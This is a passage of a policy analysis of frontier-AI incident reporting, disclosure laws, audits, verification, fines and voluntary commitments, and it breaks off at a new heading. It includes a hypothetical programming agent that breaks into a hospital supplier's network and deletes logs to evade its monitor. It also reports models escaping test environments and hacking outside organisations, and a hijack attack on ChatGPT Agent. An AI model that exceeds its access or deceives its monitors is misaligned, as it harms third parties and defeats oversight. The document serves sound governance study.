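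New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois also allows 72 hours and requires the report to go to both its emergency agency and its attorney general. California allows 15 days from discovery. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

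A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later. Members of the public can also file reports. Under New York's law and the Californian text that CounselStack reproduces, officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public. They can then pass a developer's report to other parts of government.

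All three laws also provide for a future federal system. Each state may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state's. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept only a federal system that also includes independent audits.

The EU's duty covers a broader list of harms. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. It sets no minimum of 50 victims. The Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code sets deadlines by type: two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen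 for most other harms.

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register or notify | None | Company, every two years | Company, every year | Model, within two weeks |
| Framework | Public, redacted | Public, redacted | Public, redacted, from 2028 | Full copy to AI Office; summary public if needed |
| Report at release | Public | Public | Public, machine-readable summaries | Full report to AI Office; summary public if needed |
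| Internal-use risk | Quarterly, or on developer's schedule; confidential | Quarterly, or on agreed schedule; confidential | Quarterly, or on agreed schedule; confidential | No separate regular filing |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days by type |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

The engrossed text of the Illinois Act postpones the framework to January 2028 and sets no separate date for release and incident reports, which suggests that those reports begin when the Act takes effect in 2027. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) can be read as dating them all to 2028.

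### One incident under New York's rules

Suppose a large developer with engineers in New York uses an unreleased model as a programming agent. On the night of Sunday 28 February 2027, the agent cannot finish a task with the access it has. It finds a password, breaks into the network of a company that supplies software to hospitals, and copies data. It then deletes the log entries that would have revealed the break-in and copying to the program monitoring it.

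On Monday morning an engineer notices gaps in the log. That probably doesn't start the 72-hour reporting period, since an ordinary fault could explain them. By 4 p.m. on Tuesday the security team has recovered the entries and found that the agent removed them to hide the break-in. The company now has to decide whether this is a critical safety incident.

The break-in does not qualify by itself because, although the developer lost control of its model, nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. If the agent had also copied its own weights to the supplier's servers, that would not have qualified either. The deletion of the log entries may qualify, because the agent deceived its developer to defeat monitoring, outside any test designed to make it do so. The developer must still judge whether this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the Act does not define.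 A cautious developer would report the deletion, but another might decide that an agent hiding its theft of business data is far from a catastrophe, and file a memorandum explaining why no report was due.

If the incident is reportable, the company must report it to DIGIT by four o'clock on Friday 5 March. It cannot wait for its investigation to end, because it already knows enough to hold a reasonable belief. Illinois would require a report by the same time, and California by 17 March.

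At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the developer learns that the agent also damaged a program that several hospitals use to check drug doses. Patients could die, so the developer has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to warn an appropriate authority. According to Infobae's account of DIGIT's guidance, that warning does not replace the report to the state.

The 24-hour duty has a gap. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death, but three of the four kinds of incident require harm to have already happened. In this case, the deleted log entries bring the event within the definition. If the agent had damaged the same program without deceiving anyone, the RAISE Act would not require a warning until a patient was injured. The developer would very likely warn the hospitals anyway, and other laws might require it to.

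DIGIT must review the report and consider sending it to the attorney general. The Act's reporting section does not give DIGIT the power to order the model shut down. The report is exempt from New York's public-records law, so the hospitals' patients may never learn of it from the state, except as part of an anonymous total in DIGIT's first yearly report.

### What the first year of SB 53 has produced

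Within months, OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face, and California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, broader bill, called the choice of the narrower law a mistake. In July, Anthropic said that its models had also broken out of their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations.

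OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description fits the Hugging Face attack well. However, the legislature would also have to require developers to report such conduct for the state to learn of another attack.

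The EU's broader definition has not solved the problem. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, which OpenAI did not report to the AI Office. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the duty to report depends on how the definition of a serious incident is interpreted. The definition lists deaths, disruptions and damage, and a break-in that exposes data without disabling anything does not fit easily. The institute would interpret the duty according to its purpose of keeping regulators informed, and would add incentives for voluntary reports.

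There is little published evidence on the quality of the other filings. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first summary of incidents until 2027, and that summary may be short because it will cover only incidents that met the definition. The quarterly reports on internal use are confidential. The frameworks and transparency reports are public, and outside readers can judge whether they are clear and complete, but have little means of checking whether they are true.

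Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) wrote the fullest review of SB 53 so far, *Trust but Verify*, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They concentrate on how to put the law into practice and treat it as a way of gathering evidence for later policy. They say California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident information. They also conclude that the state needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which is hard to dispute after the Hugging Face case.

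### Whether disclosure changes what companies do

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), which compares the three state laws, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A rule that prescribed a particular safety test in 2024 would probably be useless now, but a duty to explain one's tests stays current as long as companies update them. Brookings makes the related argument that SB 53 turns years of voluntary commitments into requirements that officials can enforce.

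Disclosure can change conduct in several ways. A company that must publish a risk assessment has to carry one out, or lie and risk a penalty. Employees can hold managers to a written commitment. Rival developers, journalists and researchers can compare system cards and ask why a test is missing. These pressures work better when the commitment is specific, such as a promise to run a named test before release and withhold the model if it scores above a stated level. Everyone can see if a developer breaks that promise, but almost any conduct could satisfy a promise to take appropriate measures.

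The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the RAISE Act on a list of ten objectionable kinds of state AI legislation and warned of heavy paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. The complaint about unclear requirements is fair, as the hypothetical incident shows, but the warning about paperwork seems exaggerated for companies of this size. In a year with four major releases, a large developer in New York would file four internal-use summaries, review one framework and publish four transparency reports, most of which it would have written anyway.

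Developers would have written their frameworks anyway, which is a more serious difficulty for the claim that disclosure changes conduct. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the stricter state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. New York's legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks, and justified the law by the uneven quality of what they disclosed. On this view, the main effect of disclosure laws so far is to stop a company from quietly abandoning the practice when competition makes it inconvenient. That is useful, particularly for a developer that never published much, but it achieves less than making the leading companies more careful would.

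Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises SB 53 as too weak, citing the warning in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that transparency alone is insufficient. SB 53 would penalise a company for misdescribing a dangerous practice or departing from its own framework, but it sets no minimum level of safety for that framework, so a company could describe a dangerous practice accurately and continue it. Whether this matters depends on whether anyone reads the disclosures and can act on them, and California had few public results to show in the law's first year.

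### Confidential or public reports

The states make developers' plans public but keep most incident reports confidential. There are good reasons for this secrecy. A report may describe a weakness that others could exploit before the developer fixes it, and a company will write more frankly if competitors and opposing lawyers cannot obtain the text. A regulator that needs to know about near misses depends on that frankness because it will seldom discover them on its own.

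Secrecy also keeps other developers from learning from failures, and voters from knowing whether the office they pay for is doing anything with the reports. In California, CalMatters notes, the contents of incident reports can go to the legislature and the governor, but even they may receive versions that omit what companies describe as trade secrets.

The yearly summaries are meant to make up for this, but they may struggle to do so. They must be anonymised and aggregated, yet the laws cover so few companies that readers will often be able to guess whose model was involved if a summary describes an incident in enough detail to be useful. With less detail, readers learn little more than a number. The summaries also arrive late, from January 2027 in California, from January 2028 in New York, and by January 2029 in Illinois.

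A legislature could serve the two purposes at different times. An incident report would stay confidential while the weakness was unrepaired, and the authority would publish an account of it, naming the developer, after a fixed period or once the developer had repaired the weakness. Companies would still have some reason to write guardedly, since the account would eventually be published, but they already have reason to because a confidential report can reach the attorney general.

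## Checking the reports and penalising breaches

The developer may be the only party that knows what a confidential report leaves out. Suppose the developer in the New York example decides that its agent's break-in was not reportable, and puts a memorandum in its incident files instead of sending a report. Its cloud provider knows only that the chips were in use. A government tester examining the next model will not learn about the break-in. An auditor could find the memorandum by asking for the incident files, and the engineers who recovered the log already know what happened. To catch false or missing reports, an authority needs several of these sources, because they cover different facts.

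### What cloud providers can see

Cloud providers are most useful for exposing undeclared training runs. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a provider can establish the type and amount of computation without opening a customer's work.

Billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which is enough to calculate the most computation the customer could have done. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so they cannot have completed a training run of 10^26 in that time. The maximum for 50,000 chips is 3.9 × 10^26. At a realistic 40% of peak speed, they would perform 1.6 × 10^26, which is reason enough to ask whether the customer has notified the authorities. Customers can hardly falsify billing records, and a provider that also measures how busy the chips were can estimate the actual number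 of operations.

The way machines behave reveals the type of computation they are running. Training a large model keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of data exchange between them and little internet traffic. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such measurements already to improve their service. In one experiment, software trained on a set of more than 3,000 recorded jobs distinguished ten AI model designs with 95% accuracy. However, those jobs ran in more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre, and a 5% error rate may be too high if each error results in a false accusation to a regulator. The paper therefore recommends combining automatic classification with the customer's declaration and following up doubtful cases.

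A cloud provider cannot tell what data went into a customer's model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without reading the customer's code and data. "Confidential computing", which uses secure areas on the chips, may one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. For now, cloud records can expose an undeclared run but are little help in checking whether a transparency report is true.

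A developer could also split a run among several providers, or disguise it, which would slow the run somewhat. Regulators could counter splitting by combining the providers' records and checking how fast a customer is computing as well as the total. Companies such as Google or Meta that train in their own data centres are harder to check. Heim and colleagues would apply the same rules to internal use, but the company would then be reporting on itself. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, had begun to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report their large training runs.

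### Government tests and employees

Government testers can check what a developer writes about its model's abilities. If a developer states in its transparency report that a model is no help to someone building a biological weapon, CAISI can ask the model for that help. The result applies only to the version CAISI received and does not cover past incidents or the security of the weights. Some claims cannot yet be tested. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development.

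Employees can reveal what a developer chose not to write down. Khan considers protecting them one of the easiest parts of a regime to legislate, because Congress could copy the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts, which protect people who report financial misconduct, or the provisions in California's SB 53. Legislators have to decide what an employee may disclose and to whom, who must prove why the company dismissed someone, and where the employee can complain. Vague terms are dangerous because an engineer who is unsure whether a deleted log counts as a "critical safety incident" risks their career by reporting it, unless the law protects anyone who reasonably believed that it did.

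Whistleblower protection costs a government very little, so it is surprising that the main federal proposal dropped it. The June discussion draft of the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists it in the table of contents, alongside transparency and verification. The bill that the same sponsors introduced in July has no such section. Some state legislators still want to combine whistleblower protection with transparency, as in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

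### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The July bill, H.R. 9925, is nevertheless the most detailed American proposal for checking what developers report. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules, and would override state laws on the same subjects. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the same figures.

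| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Framework, yearly audit, registration, regular summaries of internal risk |
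| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

"Large" therefore means something different here than in California and New York, where it depends on a single year's revenue. A laboratory that spends billions but has few customers would avoid the heavier state duties but not the federal audit. A laboratory that sells nothing would avoid both. The Under Secretary could raise any of the thresholds by regulation, but only Congress could lower them if cheaper training made smaller models dangerous.

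The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. The theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report its model's attack on Hugging Face under this definition.

### Audits and licensed verification

The yearly audit would check whether a large developer follows its own framework. The auditor would have access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, though the developer could forbid copying and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

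Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events and truly independent verification. The complaint about records is a good one, because the US House of Representatives text makes developers keep audit reports, assessment reports and the supporting material for years, but contains no general duty to preserve the logs of training runs or of models in use. If a developer's agent deleted its own log, the developer might have nothing to show an auditor six months later.

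The audit also accepts the developer's framework as it stands, however weak. To address this, the bill would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every framework. It would also require each very large developer to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the government to judge whether the developer's risk management is adequate. The verifier would look at internal use as well as public releases. It would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves a lot to judgement because there is no accepted way to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic.

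The procedure would run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends an assessment to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the wording before the government sees it.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will carry out the verifier's recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
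4. The developer sends the Under Secretary its own report, including that opinion, within 30 days of receiving the assessment.

If new facts undermine an earlier assessment, the verifier has seven days to submit a further report. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

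The procedure is weakest after an adverse finding but before an emergency. Developers would face fines for refusing access or failing to respond, but the bill sets no fine for leaving a deficiency uncorrected. It requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when correction is mandatory, and enforcement at this stage would depend heavily on those rules. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that developed this model of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

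The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to do the work. If no applicant qualified, or an unsympathetic official was slow to issue licences, the top tier would have no verification. Evaluators that companies already let in voluntarily would be the obvious first applicants.

### Who pays the verifier

The bill explicitly allows a large developer to pay its yearly auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result and neither has a financial interest in the other. For the top tier, it requires a developer to "retain" a verifier but doesn't specify who pays, though in practice the developer almost certainly would. Khan calls this the standard auditor-independence problem, because the company being checked hires and pays the checker.

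Verifiers' dependence on the developers that pay them is a worse problem than in financial auditing because there are so few customers. If three verifiers split six developers evenly, a verifier would lose half its income if one of its clients left. It could protect that income without falsifying anything, by accepting a doubtful explanation or describing a serious deficiency as something to improve next year.

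The bill relies on government licensing to counter this pressure. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. Verifiers must disclose their funding sources and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. They would lose their licences if models they had verified proved inadequately protected, unless they had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That exception gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. The bill also shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Few firms might enter the business without this shield, but it removes the fear of a ruinous lawsuit that helps keep financial auditors careful.

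Khan suggests rotating auditors or having someone other than the developer select them, but the bill requires neither. Independent selection seems more valuable than rotation, because an auditor that depends on the government for its next contract has less reason to please the developer, even if the developer still pays its fees.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that several competing private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, could try out different methods. Ball's scheme is optional, and developers that join it gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory and gives legal protection to the verifier instead. In both schemes the verifiers compete for the developers' business, so competition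 will improve their methods only if the government withdraws licences from lenient ones. The government may not discover that a verifier is lenient until something has gone wrong.

### Review inside the government

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government to review the most powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that he thinks outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release.

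Khan also favours considering government assessment. Governments usually license private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier laboratories. Creating a private profession to inspect them may take longer than hiring government inspectors directly. Government staff can also use classified knowledge about weapons, and no developer pays their salaries.

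Officials face other pressures. An administration can be lenient with a company it likes or harsh with one it dislikes, and a reviewer may hope for a job at a developer. Gottheimer's bill would let a developer release its model if the review was not finished in time. Khan criticises the same feature in OpenAI's proposal, because the check fails when the agency is overloaded. Automatically extending the review for a short time would be safer, though more expensive for the developer.

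The checks in the two bills would cover different things, so Congress could adopt both. A review before release can test a model for knowledge about weapons but cannot cover the company's conduct for the rest of the year. A verifier with continuing access can monitor internal use and incident handling, and is therefore more likely to discover a missing report. If Congress chose only one, the small number of developers would be a reason to choose government assessment, provided the agency had a stable budget and published its methods.

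### What a fine is worth

According to the New York State Senate text, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The FRONTIER Act also sets a maximum of $1 million but counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

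A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, New York's minimum for a large developer, and 0.005% for a company with $20 billion.

A company that cares only about money will hide an incident if the gain from hiding it exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine:

expected penalty = p × F

Suppose the developer with $20 billion in revenue conceals that the agent broke in and deleted the log. Reporting this would have delayed a launch and cost the developer $50 million. Assume that each law required a report and that the authority has a 20% chance of discovering the omission. If the authority discovers it, it does so 180 days after the deadline, and the developer pays the maximum fine.

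| Law | Maximum fine | Expected penalty at 20% | Detection chance needed to outweigh $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | $0.2 million | No chance is high enough |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $0.6 million | No chance is high enough |
| FRONTIER Act, 180 days | $180 million | $36 million | 28% |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $120 million | 8% |

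In this case New York's fine would not deter the developer even if discovery were certain. The federal bill's fine would almost deter it, and would do so if detection were more likely. If auditors and protected employees raised the chance of detection from 20% to 50%, the expected penalty would rise to $90 million with the same fine. Counting the penalty by the day also gives a developer that has missed a deadline a reason to confess early, which a single fixed fine does not.

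These figures exaggerate the legal risk, because authorities seldom impose the maximum. They also leave out lawsuits, lost customers and the embarrassment of discovery, which may worry a large developer more than any fine in New York. The $50 million gain is an assumption. A confidential report to DIGIT may do a developer very little harm, in which case a small fine could be enough. A report under the FRONTIER Act could lead to an emergency order, so developers would have more to gain from not reporting. Penalties for withholding reports therefore need to be higher where regulators have stronger powers to act on them.

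### Stopping a model under export law

The federal government's most forceful action against an AI developer so far did not rest on an AI statute. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

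Bloomberg also saw a copy of Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. According to its account, carried in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick required a licence for any foreign access, threatened civil and criminal penalties, and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation meant to keep American technology from foreign military intelligence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* says it is novel both to treat an AI model as a controlled item and to claim that giving someone access to it is an export.

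Accounts of the cause differ. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable's safeguards that might help attackers, and that Amazon's chief executive passed the warning to officials. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and the response disproportionate. A senior administration official instead blamed the company's "recklessness" in reacting to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). On 26 June Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to steps that included proactively finding and addressing security risks, as DW reported from a letter seen by Reuters.

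The government took two leading models off the market within hours, without a hearing, and kept Fable unavailable for about 18 days. If the developer had annual revenue of $20 billion and the two models earned a tenth of it, the interruption would have cost nearly $100 million, about a hundred times New York's fine for a first violation. Such an interruption is a far more serious threat than the fine to a developer deciding whether to cooperate.

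The export order was a fast but poorly targeted method of enforcement. Export law concerns foreigners, and Americans lost access to the model only because Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality. A company that could do so might have kept offering Americans a model the government considered dangerous. Other developers also had no published standard for what would bring a similar order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that such decisions can accumulate into rules that nobody had the chance to comment on.

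The FRONTIER Act would replace it with a defined emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally receive notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there was no time. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order with evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on fresh findings, and a federal court in Washington could review it. Violating an order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison. An order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's output, so developers could not use distillation to get around it.

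The bill would make this section the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out another letter like Lutnick's if officials cited such a risk. If they cited espionage or foreign military use, as the June letter did, the bill might not rule it out, and a court would then have to decide what their real reason was.

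## Voluntary commitments compared with legal duties

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, so federal oversight of AI developers still depends mostly on what they agree to do. Since 2023 they have agreed to test their models, publish plans for managing the risks, and let officials and outside researchers inspect their work. Some of these promises go further than any American law now in force, but companies can revise or narrowly interpret them, and several have.

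### Promises to governments, 2023 to 2025

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. According to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023), they promised to carry out security testing, partly by independent experts, to share information about risks, and to invest in protection against hackers and disloyal employees. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in 2024. O'Brien and Miller, reporting for the Associated Press, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

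Sixteen companies made more specific commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The frontier AI frameworks that state law now requires developed from these documents. The signatories included companies largely beyond the reach of American law, such as Zhipu in China and Naver in South Korea.

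METR's list of published frameworks, dated a few days before the French summit, includes those of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. However, xAI had published only a draft, and though it promised a final version within three months, it released it after about six.

These arrangements raised little money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, set up an AI Safety Fund that year with a little over $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. That starting capital roughly equaled CAISI's current annual allocation. The fund gives grants to independent researchers but does not check whether its donors keep their promises.

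### Testing agreements with CAISI and the British institute

Anthropic and OpenAI first signed testing agreements with CAISI in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had renegotiated both and added Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let officials evaluate models before and after release. OpenAI has a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute.

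In July 2025, for example, CAISI's experts tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the experts first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the agent, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. A disclosure law would not have revealed the flaws, because OpenAI did not know about them.

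It is hard to tell how free a company is to refuse a government request. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the government had asked for the limit. Two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, which gave OpenAI a good reason to agree.

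The administration also has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, but it was keeping the contents private in August (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*), so outsiders could not judge whether a company was following it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed a one-page accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the central passage, which sets out four layers of control:

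1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how far it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
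4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

None of the four layers provides for a report outside the company, whether to the government or the public, and none settles who pays the auditor. A company faces no consequences for a breach, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026), though Trump called the accord "morally binding". The article also quotes the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, who objected that companies can "define what counts as safety".

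The accord now has some deadlines. Officials met the six companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls and a board committee's first review are due a month later. The companies will therefore hire their auditors before they have to decide what standards the auditors should use.

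Governments outside the United States have also continued to seek voluntary commitments. In November 2026, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and others endorsed a non-binding French-led statement, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, the signatories would build a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format so that readers could compare models. They also promised early warnings of serious incidents.

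### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than the accord asks. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding independent evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged to give outsiders "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Until then evaluators had worked under tighter restrictions. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of the tests before publication (METR, 2026).

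Under new terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees have desks and company hardware, and see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six may not share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

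Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions, but will see less than METR does.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

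- *Apollo Research* has six people working inside the company for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.
- *Transluce* has about six weeks to review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
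- *Goodfire* will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's publishing terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring program was switched off for a week, Apollo could check the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot reveal the claim itself without independent evidence.

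Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The assessments are useful research projects, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. In particular, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a regulator would most want an outsider to check.

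Better access would not solve every problem. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Mother Jones reports that the researchers had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### Who pays the evaluators

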